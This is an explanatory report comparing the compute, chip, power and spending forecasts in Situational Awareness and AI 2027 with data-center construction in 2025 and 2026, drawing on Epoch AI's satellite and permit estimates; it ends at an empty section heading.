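# AI 2027 and Situational Awareness on compute and data centers: the forecasts compared with the buildout of 2025 and 2026

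## The two forecasts and the units they are measured in

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) are widely read forecasts of AI development in the second half of the 2020s. Both predict that AI systems will match human researchers and then far surpass them, possibly as early as 2027, and both tie that prediction to compute, the processing capacity of the specialized chips that train and run AI models. They therefore include predictions about things that can be counted or measured, such as chips, buildings, and megawatts of electricity. Enough has been built in 2025 and 2026 to check many of these predictions.

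According to Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says the company treated his request for outside experts' comments on a safety document as a leak, as The New Atlantis recounts in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. When he announced the series, he wrote, "Virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI." He drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and what he calls "SF-gossip", and some of the building projects he offers as evidence were only rumors when he wrote.

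Aschenbrenner also stood to gain if other investors came to share his view, because he launched an investment fund of the same name alongside the essays. The fund bought into chip makers, cloud providers and power companies, as The Straits Times reports in *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?* It borrowed to buy shares, and when AI stocks fell in July 2026 it had to sell most of its public holdings, according to Buchwald (2026) in *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained*. He has since explored rebuilding it, as Hedgeweek reports in *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. The fund's performance doesn't show whether his megawatt figures were right, since a fund that trades on borrowed money can collapse in a month while data center construction continues.

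The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in the first week of April 2025. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI governance researcher who left the company because he thought it was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He wrote the scenario with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the forecaster Eli Lifland, and the blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it to make it more engaging. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month and has two alternative endings. In AXRP's podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they wrote it because people talked about AI takeover in the abstract, and hardly anyone had worked through a whole scenario in a form that others could dispute. Their stated goal was "predictive accuracy". In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had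 been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI), and that their median dates were somewhat later.

The compute numbers in *AI 2027* come mostly from a supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). Dean specializes in forecasting chip production and usage, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. Lifland told AXRP that the team did much of this work early and carried it more or less straight into the scenario, and that they could still adjust the compute figures afterwards without changing the story much. The compute forecast is therefore fairly separate from the rest of the scenario, and either could turn out right even if the other fails.

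### Why compute matters to both stories

Aschenbrenner divides AI progress into growth in compute, more efficient algorithms, and "unhobbling", his term for turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out long tasks. He gives compute and algorithms equal weight, with each roughly tripling every year. *AI 2027* similarly attributes about half of current progress to better algorithms.

More compute allows larger training runs, which tend to produce more capable models. Both forecasts focus on what happens after that, when AI systems begin to do AI research themselves. Aschenbrenner imagines hundreds of millions of automated researchers making a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. Each running copy of a model occupies chips, so the number of researchers depends on how many chips a company has. The researchers also need chips for their experiments, and Dean expects that a shortage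 of these will eventually limit progress more than the number of researchers does. In his forecast, the leading company's experiments go from 4% of its compute in 2024 to 35% in late 2027, while running the automated researchers takes only about 6%. He sees little point in running more of them because there would be too few chips to test their ideas.

This is why a company's total capacity matters to these scenarios, and not only the size of its largest training run.

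### FLOP, H100-equivalents and megawatts

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts, such as 1.5 × 2.25. Forecasters measure a training run by its total FLOP and a chip by how many FLOP it can do per second. The AI Futures Project estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Nvidia's H100, the standard high-end AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers (numbers stored as 16 binary digits). If 100,000 of them ran at peak for four months without waiting for data, they would do about 10^27 FLOP. Real training falls well short of peak. Dean assumes between 20 and 40% of peak in different parts of his supplement, with the lowest figure for post-training (the further training after a model's first large run). He estimates that a run of this size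 would do about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Companies use many kinds of chip, so the number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing capacity. An H100-equivalent (H100e) expresses capacity as the number of H100s with the same peak processing performance, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as 2 H100e. Dean converts by Total Processing Performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware and data centers, divides a chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by the H100's peak of 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second (Epoch AI, *Methodology*). The two methods agree for chips that, like the H100, run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long.

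The H100e measures only arithmetic speed, but running a finished model often depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory. Dean switches to a memory-based unit when he estimates how many AI researchers a company could run. Some published conversions to H100e are also loose. The *Situational Awareness* chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* converts the roughly 25,000 A100 chips (the generation before the H100) that trained GPT-4 to about 10,000 H100e. Using the A100's peak speed from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives a figure nearer 7,500. The difference hardly matters in a table whose rows go up tenfold, but it would in a finer comparison.

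An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so growth from 10,000 H100e to 100,000 is one OOM, and growth from 10,000 to a million is two. Half an OOM is the square root of ten, or about 3.2, so growing by half an OOM a year means multiplying by about 3.2 each year, or by ten every two years.

A data center's power capacity can be measured in two ways. IT power is the electrical capacity for servers, networking and storage. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and losses, so a building with 100 megawatts (MW) of IT power and 20 MW of overhead has 120 MW of facility power. Where Epoch AI has no better evidence, it estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centers, such as Google and Amazon) and by 1.4 for everyone else. Both measures describe the most a site can draw. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption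 is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, because chips are sometimes idle and need maintenance.

One example is Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus where OpenAI uses chips owned by the cloud company Oracle. Epoch AI lists its combined peak in March 2026, when two buildings were operating, as 5.04 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second.

- Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, do about 5 × 10^15 such operations per second each, so the total corresponds to 100,800 chips.
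- Dividing the same total by the H100's 1.979 × 10^15 gives 254,674 H100e. Each Blackwell chip counts for about two and a half H100s.
- The IT power is 206 MW, or about 2 kilowatts (kW) per chip with its share of the servers and network.
- Multiplying by 1.4 for cooling and other overhead gives a facility power of 288 MW.

The final digits come from the division and not from anyone counting chips. All the same, "100,000 chips", "250,000 H100-equivalents", "200 megawatts" and "290 megawatts" are all fair descriptions of these two buildings, and a newspaper might print any of them. (The campus has grown a good deal since.)

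Newer chips do more work per watt, so a forecast can be right about compute and still be wrong about power. Situational Awareness uses 1 kW per H100e, cooling included, for every year. Dean's figure falls from 1 kW in 2024 to 0.55 kW in 2027. A million H100e in 2026 would therefore need 1 gigawatt (GW, a thousand megawatts) by Aschenbrenner's figure and 0.7 GW by Dean's.

### Cluster, fleet and world stock

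People quote compute figures at three very different scales, and much of the confusion about these forecasts comes from mixing them up. Dean's estimates for late 2024 show roughly how far apart the scales are.

| Scale | What it covers | Estimate for late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Chips networked so that they can work on one training run | About 100,000 H100s (OpenAI's largest) |
| Fleet | All the computing capacity one company uses, across every site | About 460,000 H100e (OpenAI) |
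| World stock | All the AI computing capacity available anywhere | About 8.5 million H100e |

OpenAI's largest cluster had a little over a fifth of the company's compute, and the company had about a twentieth of the world's. Anyone who checked a prediction about a single cluster against the world total would be off by a factor of 85.

Outsiders can rarely see a training cluster directly, but they can see a campus, which is one or more buildings close together under one owner or operator. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that the buildings lie less than 10 km apart, and they may or may not share a network. Campus size is the best available proxy for cluster size. It can overstate cluster size, because part of a campus may serve customers while another part trains a model. It can also understate it, because a company may spread one training run over several sites, which Dean thinks the leading developers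 will try with two or three data centers. Aschenbrenner distinguishes a cluster from a company's whole fleet, noting that only about 45,000 of the 350,000 H100s Meta had bought were in its largest training clusters.

Fleets are also hard to compare because the company using a chip often does not own it. The Abilene chips, for example, count toward Oracle's fleet by ownership and OpenAI's by use. Dean forecasts both ownership and use, and most of what *AI 2027* says about OpenBrain concerns use. For Google and Meta, he also separates the share used to develop AGI, about 30% in 2024, from the much larger share used for things like recommendation systems.

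One year's production can be mistaken for the total world stock. Dean estimates that 5 million H100e were produced during 2024 and that 8.5 million existed at the end of that year.

The best-known table in *Situational Awareness* covers the largest training cluster. Aschenbrenner starts from the GPT-4 cluster and adds one order of magnitude every two years, and he labels the results "rough back-of-the-envelope calculations". A second table covers worldwide spending and yearly chip shipments. Most of the numbers in *AI 2027* describe the leading company's fleet of chips and the world's total stock. Because the two forecasts often measure different things, a site that is very large by the standard of one may have little bearing on the other.

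Dean is also more confident about some of his numbers than others. He describes his sections on chip production (the world stock) and on how companies divide the chips (the fleets) as uncertain but informed forecasts from public information. He calls most of his section on how the leading company uses its chips a "best guess". He also describes his sections on automated research and on training runs, costs and power as "informed", but warns in his summary that these, like the usage section, depend far more on AI improving as fast as it does in the story. His estimate of the size of a training run relies on the usage section because he multiplies the world stock by the leading company's share and then by the fraction of that share used for training (40% until 2027). If real training runs are smaller than he predicted, there may be fewer chips than he forecast, which would count against his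 production forecast, or the company may have the chips but be using them for something else, which would not.

The AI Futures Project considers its forecast through 2026 "substantially more grounded" than the rest, because the forecast mostly extends existing trends until 2027, when it predicts that AI will begin to speed up its own development.

### From announcement to running chips

A large data center takes about two years to build, and companies quote its size in gigawatts from the first press release onward. An announcement alone may commit nobody to much. A project is contracted once companies have signed for the land, the power or the computing capacity. Construction comes next, and outsiders such as Epoch AI's analysts can follow it in satellite images by looking for cleared land, then roofs, then cooling equipment. A building is energized when electricity reaches it, either from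 the public grid or from on-site generation, usually gas turbines at the data center itself. The building may still be empty at that point, and nobody can train a model there until the owner has installed the chips and got them running.

Operational capacity is what a site can run today. Planned capacity is what it is meant to have when its current building program is complete, though it may never reach it. Epoch AI notes that Crusoe, a data-center developer, cut its plans for the Goodnight site in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025.

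One campus can be at several stages at once. In March 2026, Abilene had two buildings running, two that looked complete but were not fully operational, a fifth under construction and a sixth without chillers. The campus had 288 MW of facility power in operation, while Crusoe, which is building it, planned 1.2 GW, about four times as much. Someone could have used the planned figure to argue that the buildout was ahead of a forecast, or the operating figure to argue that it was behind.

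It matters which stage each prediction refers to. Aschenbrenner's series begins with a cluster that had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and he extends the trend from there, so he probably means that each cluster on his list should be able to train a model in the year he gives. As evidence that the trend would continue, he cited projects at much earlier stages: a 1 GW campus that Amazon had bought, a cluster of the same size rumored to be under construction in Kuwait, and a $100 billion project that Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly discussing for 2028. *AI 2027* likewise predicts that a Chinese site will have the power in place in mid-2026 for what would be the largest cluster in the world, but not that the chips will be installed by then.

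Even a count of chips depends on whether it includes chips that have been produced but aren't yet running. Dean builds up his world stock from chips produced, and Epoch AI assumes about three months between a chip's sale and its deployment in a data center. Dean expects the stock to grow by a factor of 2.25 each year, and at that rate a three-month lag makes the total produced about a fifth larger than the total in operation.

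## What each forecast predicted, number by number

Both forecasts are extrapolations. Aschenbrenner applied a single growth rate to the largest training cluster. Dean estimated how fast chips would improve and how many the industry could make, combined the two into a growth rate for world compute, and then worked out how much of that compute the leading company would have.

### Aschenbrenner's training clusters

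*Situational Awareness*, in the chapter "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster", starts from the GPT-4 cluster and projects growth of half an order of magnitude (about 3x) a year. It assumes 1 kW of power for each H100-equivalent GPU.

| Year | Largest training cluster | Power | Cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | $500 million |
| About 2024 | 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | Billions |
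| About 2026 | 1 million H100e | 1 GW | Tens of billions |
| About 2028 | 10 million H100e | 10 GW | Hundreds of billions |
| About 2030 | 100 million H100e | 100 GW | Over $1 trillion |

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. Measured strictly from that date, the trend reaches about 320,000 H100e in August 2025, a little under half a million at the end of 2025, a million in August 2026, and about 1.5 million at the end of 2026. Aschenbrenner's round numbers don't support that much precision, but the in-between values help in judging a cluster that opened in 2025.

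Situational Awareness bases its growth rate for clusters on the historical growth of training compute, which it estimates earlier in the series. Training compute depends on how long a run lasts as well as on how many chips it uses. Using the same rate for clusters therefore implicitly assumes that runs won't get much longer and that companies won't get much more computation from each chip.

An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,400 with cooling, networking and storage included, as the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates. Aschenbrenner used 1,000 watts for his power figure because he expected chips to become somewhat more efficient. If efficiency improved much faster than he expected, he thought companies would use the same amount of power and get more computing out of it. By his reasoning, the power column should then still be about right, and the chip column should be too low.

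Situational Awareness checks its $500 million estimate for the GPT-4 cluster in two ways. Renting 25,000 A100s at $1 an hour each for two to three years would cost between $440 million and $660 million. Buying 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each would cost $250 million, and chips are about half the cost of a cluster, so the total would be about $500 million. At the same price per H100-equivalent, the 2030 cluster would cost $5 trillion. The paper reduces this to about $1 trillion by assuming that compute per dollar improves by something like 35% a year, and adds that $1 trillion might well buy three times as much compute as its table shows.

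Aschenbrenner's argument about AGI doesn't depend on the trillion-dollar cluster in the last row. He thinks it "pretty likely" that AGI will need a cluster costing about $100 billion, the size he forecasts for 2028, or less. The trillion-dollar cluster might be for superintelligence, or for AGI if it turns out harder to build than he expects.

### Aschenbrenner's worldwide totals

A second table in Situational Awareness covers total AI investment. The last column compares AI chips with the output of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. A wafer is the silicon disc that a factory cuts into chips.

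| Year | AI investment that year | AI chips shipped that year (H100e) | Power, as a share of US electricity production | Share of TSMC's leading-edge wafers at 2024 capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| About 2026 | $500 billion | Tens of millions | 5% | 25% |
| About 2028 | $2 trillion | 100 million | 20% | 100% |
| About 2030 | $8 trillion | Many hundreds of millions | 100% | Four times capacity |

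Situational Awareness predicts that investment will roughly double each year, while the largest cluster will roughly triple. Aschenbrenner expects there to be fewer leading developers over time, so the largest cluster will hold a bigger share of the world's chips.

The percentages in the electricity column are worldwide AI power divided by US electricity production. Situational Awareness uses this comparison to give a sense of scale and notes that not all of the demand will be in the United States. The US produces about 4,250 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, an average output of about 485 GW, so the 5% forecast for 2026 is about 24 GW worldwide, running around the clock. The percentages seem to cover only one year's chips. A hundred million H100e at 1 kW each would draw 100 GW, or about the 20% forecast for 2028, and the 5–10 million shipped in 2024 would draw 5–10 GW, or the 1–2% listed for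 that year. Adding the chips from earlier years would raise the percentages.

### World compute in *AI 2027*

Dean splits the growth of world compute into increases in compute per unit of chip area and increases in the total chip area the industry makes.

AI 2027 assumes that chip performance per unit of area grows 1.35 times a year, a historical trend from Epoch AI, and checks that rate against Nvidia's products. It predicted that Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, would be six times as fast as the H100 with about 2.4 times the chip area, a gain of 2.5 times per unit of area over three years. Growth of 1.35 times a year gives nearly the same gain over three years, about 2.46 times.

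For the second part he looked for the slowest step in manufacturing. He ruled out the wafers, because AI chips used at most 3% of the relevant TSMC production in 2023. That left two steps that are more specific to AI chips:

- Advanced packaging joins a processor to its memory. TSMC had announced that it would expand this capacity by 1.6 times a year through 2026.
- High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that can feed data to the processor quickly. SK Hynix, the largest supplier, projected that demand would grow by 1.6 times.

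Dean thought both companies would beat these figures and double their capacity each year. He then divided that factor of two by 1.2, because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make, to get about 1.65. The two adjustments nearly cancel, so his forecast for chip production is close to what the manufacturers were already saying.

Multiplying 1.35 by 1.65 gives 2.23, which he rounds to 2.25.

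| Year | World stock at year-end (H100e) | Produced in the year (H100e) | Power needed | Data-center spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (estimate) | 8.5 million | 5 million | 9 GW | $270 billion |
| 2025 | 18 million | 11 million | 15 GW | $400 billion |
| 2026 | 40 million | 25 million | 29 GW | $600 billion |
| 2027 | 100 million | 60 million | 62 GW | $1 trillion |

Growth in the 2027 row is a little faster than the trend because Dean assumes AI systems will be helping to design chips by then. The 2025 and 2026 rows don't include that boost, so they are a test of ordinary industrial forecasting.

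Multiplying the stock by his power per H100e for the same year gives 28 GW for 2026 and 55 GW for 2027. His power totals are somewhat higher, probably because older, less efficient chips are still running.

Dean expects about 50 GW of the 2027 total to be in the United States, which he puts at around 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. Aschenbrenner's figure for 2028 is 20%, but much of the gap arises because he uses average power production instead of capacity. Power plants don't run at full output all the time, so US capacity (about 1.35 terawatts) is nearly three times average production. Measured against US production, Dean's 29 GW for the end of 2026 would be 6%, and the 62 GW for 2027 would be 13%.

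The two forecasts are close on world totals for 2026. Situational Awareness predicted $500 billion of investment, tens of millions of H100 equivalents shipped, and 24 GW of power. AI 2027 predicted $600 billion, 25 million H100 equivalents, and 29 GW. AI 2027 was written ten months later and could use estimates of what companies had actually bought in 2024, so the agreement is not quite as impressive as it looks.

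### The leading company's share

Dean uses OpenAI as his example of a leading company. He has its share of world compute rising from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027, as AI revenue brings in capital and the largest developers outbid everyone else. Growth of 1.5 times a year in the share, on top of 2.25 times in the world stock, makes 3.4 times a year. Over three years that is a factor of about 40. In another part of the supplement he has the share growing by 1.4 times a year, which would bring the total to about 31 times. (Going from 5% to 20% in three years actually takes nearly 1.6 times a year.)

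His figures for the company's average use are:

- 250,000 H100e in 2024
- 1 million in 2025
- 4 million in 2026
- 7 million in the first quarter of 2027, rising to 15 million in the last

These averages are lower than the company's year-end totals. Its compute would grow 3.4 times a year, from 460,000 H100e in December 2024 to about 1.6 million at the end of 2025 and 5.3 million at the end of 2026. He expects the company to need about 10 GW by December 2027.

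Dean also forecast which companies would own the new chips, based on the budgets they had announced for 2025. Microsoft had announced $80 billion. He assumed that it would spend 70% of this on AI servers, up from 55% the year before, which would buy 2.4 million H100e at $23,000 each. The same method gives 2.2 million each for Amazon and Google, 1.6 million for Meta and 1.3 million for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. These add up to 9.7 million, out of 11 million produced worldwide. That leaves only 1.3 million for Oracle, the smaller cloud companies and all of China, so at least one of the company figures is probably too high or the production figure too low.

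### The training runs

The names Agent-0, Agent-1 and so on belong to OpenBrain's successive models. Dean's figures for the first three are:

| Model | Training period | World stock (H100e) | Company's share | Portion used for training | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 – May 2025 | 10 million | 6% | 40% | 10^27 FLOP |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | 18 million | 9% | 40% | 4 × 10^27 FLOP |
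| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | 38 million | 14% | 36% | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |

For Agent-1, 9% of 18 million H100e is 1.6 million, and 40% of that is about 650,000. Running that many for eight months at 30% of peak speed gives 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Later in 2027, Agent-3 and Agent-4 each add 10^28 FLOP of training to what came before.

These totals include post-training, which Dean expects to take half of the company's training compute in 2025 and 60% in 2026. An estimate that covers only a real model's pre-training run should therefore be about half the total in the table.

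The two forecasts diverge most on training runs. If training compute grows from the AI Futures Project's figure of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 at Aschenbrenner's rate of half an order of magnitude a year, the largest run reaches about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP in February 2026 and 4 × 10^27 in March 2027. Dean's figures for those months are nearly four and five times as high, respectively. Much of the difference comes from run length, because GPT-4 trained for about three months and Agent-2 trains for a year. At least one early reader doubted that investors would pay for training runs on this scale.

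### Where the story and the supplement differ

The AI 2027 story describes OpenBrain's data centers in a note to the "Late 2025" chapter as "a network of datacenter campuses sprawled across the country" with the computing power of 2.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e). OpenBrain has spent $100 billion on the network so far and has 2 GW of power draw online. Construction under way will at least double the network through 2026.

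The note calls this network a cluster. Billions of dollars' worth of fiber-optic cable lets the campuses work almost as if they were next door to each other, so the network counts as a single training cluster. It is about five times the size that Aschenbrenner's trend gives for the end of 2025, but no single site in the story has to be that big. A company with 2 GW spread over ten connected sites in late 2025 would have matched the prediction, while 2 GW on one campus would have gone well beyond it.

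The network in the story is also larger than Dean's supplement implies. The supplement's forecast of a 9% share of 18 million H100e comes to 1.6 million for roughly the same months, about a third less than the story's 2.5 million.

A similar gap appears in the training figures. According to the story, the new data centers could train a model with 10^28 FLOP, while a graphic on the AI Futures Project's page gives Agent-1 4 × 10^27, the same as the supplement. These can both be right. A run of 10^28 FLOP would take all 2.5 million H100e for 150 days at about 30% of peak, and Agent-1 gets only part of the company's compute. The fair test for a real model of early 2026 is therefore 4 × 10^27. (The story also describes 10^28 as a thousand times GPT-4's training compute, but by its own figure for GPT-4 it is 500 times.)

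For 2026, the differences are mostly in power and money. A panel of key metrics in the story puts AI's peak power use at 38 GW worldwide, including 33 GW in the United States, while the supplement puts the worldwide figure at 29 GW. OpenBrain needs 6 GW. Its revenue for the year is $35 billion in the panel and $45 billion in the supplement. The panel also lists $1 trillion of "global AI capex", but the small print defines this as the cost of all the compute then in use, not one year's spending, so the figure to compare with 2026 spending is Dean's $600 billion.

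AI 2027 also predicted that China would keep about 12% of the world's AI compute, growing from 1.5 million H100 equivalents in mid-2025 to 3 million in mid-2026.

### What each forecast expected to hold growth back

Aschenbrenner thought electricity would probably be the biggest constraint on supply. He wrote in 2024 that it was already the binding one for clusters of 1 GW and above, because the grid had little spare capacity and long-term contracts tied up much of the rest. A company might wait a year for chips, but it would wait much longer for power, land and permits. (He thought natural gas could solve the problem.)

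AI 2027 and Situational Awareness both predict that packaging and memory will be the main limits on chip production in the near term, and that wafers will become a problem only later. Situational Awareness describes packaging and memory as comparatively easy to expand. AI 2027 predicts that wafer supply will slow the growth of production after 2027, while Situational Awareness predicts that by about 2028 AI chips will need as much leading-edge capacity as TSMC had in total in 2024.

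Power is never a constraint in Dean's model. He estimates how many chips the industry can make, then adds up the electricity they would need. He compares the total with US generating capacity but doesn't ask whether a utility could connect a given site in time. The fiber network in the story makes this omission less serious, because a company that can train across many campuses doesn't need several gigawatts in one place. Aschenbrenner also recognized this, and called how far training could be spread out a key uncertainty.

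A shortage of electricity would directly limit the clusters Aschenbrenner predicted, a risk he named. Dean's count of chips produced could still be right, but if some of those chips sat in warehouses, his figures for power and for compute in use would be too high.

Both forecasts also depended on revenue, because weak revenue could have slowed spending even without a shortage of power or chips. Situational Awareness extrapolated from OpenAI's revenue, which was doubling about every six months, and suggested that a large technology company might reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by the middle of 2026. AI 2027 predicted much less, with $14 billion for the leading company in 2025 and $45 billion in 2026.

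### Claims that 2025 and 2026 can test

Dean's stock and power figures are for the end of the year. From the end of 2025 to the end of September 2026, his world stock would grow from 18 million H100e to about 33 million, and the power it needs would grow from 15 GW to about 25 GW. A count made in autumn 2026 should be compared with those September figures, not with his totals for the end of 2026.

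| Quantity | Date | Prediction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training cluster | About 2026 | 1 million H100e, 1 GW, tens of billions of dollars | Situational Awareness |
| Worldwide AI investment | About 2026 | $500 billion a year | Situational Awareness |
| AI chips shipped | About 2026 | Tens of millions of H100e a year | Situational Awareness |
| Worldwide AI power | About 2026 | Equal to 5% of US electricity production | Situational Awareness |
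| World stock | End of 2025; end of 2026 | 18 million H100e; 40 million | Dean |
| AI chips produced | 2025; 2026 | 11 million H100e; 25 million | Dean |
| Worldwide AI power | End of 2025; end of 2026 | 15 GW; 29 GW (38 GW in the story) | Dean |
| Data-center spending | 2025; 2026 | $400 billion; $600 billion | Dean |
| New AI power draw in the US | During 2025 | Over 5 GW | AI Futures Project |
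| Chips added by owner | During 2025 | Microsoft 2.4 million H100e, Amazon and Google 2.2 million each, Meta 1.6 million, xAI 1.3 million | Dean |
| Leading company's average use | 2025; 2026 | 1 million H100e; 4 million | Dean |
| Leading company's share of world compute | Jul 2025 – Feb 2026; Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | 9%; 14% | Dean |
| Leading company's network of campuses | Late 2025 | 2.5 million H100e, 2 GW online, $100 billion spent | AI Futures Project |
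| Leading company's power | 2026 | 6 GW | AI Futures Project |
| Largest training run | By May 2025; by Feb 2026; by Mar 2027 | 10^27 FLOP; 4 × 10^27; 2 × 10^28 | Dean |
| China's AI compute | Mid-2026 | 3 million H100e, about 12% of the world's | AI Futures Project |
| Chinese national AI site | Mid-2026 | Power in place for what would be the world's largest single-site cluster, chips at least a year away | AI Futures Project |

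## Satellite and permit evidence on the largest sites

Aschenbrenner's table of training clusters is the easiest of these predictions to check from outside, because a company can't easily hide a building that uses hundreds of megawatts. But nobody publishes a list of training clusters, so campuses have to serve as a proxy. The database behind Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

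That share is very uncertain. For early November, Epoch AI estimated 45%, with a 90% range of 30 to 78%. Its analysts looked for the biggest sites first, so any they missed are probably small or outside the United States. The gaps therefore matter less when testing forecasts of the largest site than when testing forecasts of the world total. The database is also unreliable for measuring growth in total capacity, because it began with only 13 sites in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), and some of the increase since then comes from finding sites that already existed.

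### How Epoch AI estimates a site

The analysts first find sites through company announcements, news, permits and social media, and sometimes come across one data center while looking for another. They learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from a New York Times article, then searched satellite images of Madison County until they found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings that looked like those on an Amazon campus they already knew in Indiana. They distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory by its combination of large cooling units outside the building or on its roof, a row of diesel backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

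Free, low-resolution satellite images are enough to show when the land was cleared and the roofs were finished. To estimate capacity, Epoch AI buys sharper images, ideally with 30 centimeters or less per pixel, and counts the cooling units and their fans. This works because nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, and AI chips produce a lot of it in a small space. According to Epoch AI, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips uses over 100 kW, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center.

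The analysts built a statistical model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It uses a unit's type, floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans to estimate how much heat the unit can remove. The analysts multiply that estimate by the number of units, then divide by an allowance for heat from power supplies and lighting to get the IT power.

At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, for example, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model gave 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is equivalent to about 212 MW by standard engineering conversions.

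When a company discloses how many chips it has installed, Epoch AI estimates the IT power by multiplying that number by the server power per chip and adding 14% for other IT equipment. It considers this more reliable than counting fans, but it seldom has the chip counts. More often it starts with the IT power, infers the likely chip from what the owner had been buying about three months earlier, and calculates how many of those chips the power could support. At these sites, any error in reading the cooling equipment carries over into the H100e figure, and a wrong guess about the chip adds another.

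Product specifications suggest that the cooling model could be off by a factor of two in either direction, but it has been more accurate in practice. In the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right. Where it had other figures for comparison, the model's estimates were 77 to 118% of those figures. Epoch AI had tuned the model on this reference data, so the test makes the model look more accurate than it is. Overall, Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a site listed at 1,000 MW, that means a range of about 700 to 1,400 MW.

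Comparing several sources for the same site narrows the range of power estimates. Epoch AI had six sources for Stargate Abilene, which gave between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building, and it settled on 147 MW. It has also made mistakes. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

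The fan-counting method doesn't work on some Amazon buildings. New Carlisle, an Amazon campus in Indiana used by the AI company Anthropic, has no external cooling equipment to count, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. The estimate relies instead on regulatory filings, third-party reports and the efficiency of Trainium2, Amazon's own AI chip. Images still show which buildings are finished. When Epoch AI put the site at 910 MW, it noted that buildings 17 and 18 had roofs but workers were still installing the generators and cooling around them, and that the land for buildings 19 to 32 was bare.

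The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI has published its methodology but has not detailed how to analyze the images. Outsiders can therefore check Epoch's calculations more easily than its interpretation of the images.

### The largest sites in November 2026

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed New Carlisle as the largest site on November 6, 2026, with about 1,037 MW of operational IT power. Colossus 2, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), had about 946 MW, and Stargate Abilene had about 824 MW. Epoch AI's November 23 database update put Colossus 2 back in first place. The facility power figures below come from Epoch AI's standard multipliers.

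| Site | Chip owner | IT power | Facility power (approx.) | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,740 MW | 1,475,000 H100e |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 1,240 MW | 818,000 H100e |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,150 MW | 1,019,000 H100e |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 810 MW | 770,000 H100e |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 760 MW | 769,000 H100e |

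The order at the top means little because New Carlisle and Colossus 2 have traded places twice since September, and the differences between them have always been smaller than the error in the estimates. The difference between the rankings by IT power and by computing capacity is more informative. New Carlisle has about a quarter more IT power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, because its Trainium2 chips use more electricity for the same amount of arithmetic than Abilene's Nvidia chips.

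No Chinese site comes near the top five, although *AI 2027* predicted that one would have enough power for the world's largest cluster by mid-2026, if not yet the chips. The most powerful Chinese site that Epoch AI had found by September was Huawei's at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with 242 MW of IT power from July. That is a quarter of what Colossus 2 had then, and Epoch AI puts Horinger's computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. The prediction looks wrong so far, but Epoch AI concentrates on the United States, and a site with power but no chips would be easier to miss than a working one.

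### The compute record

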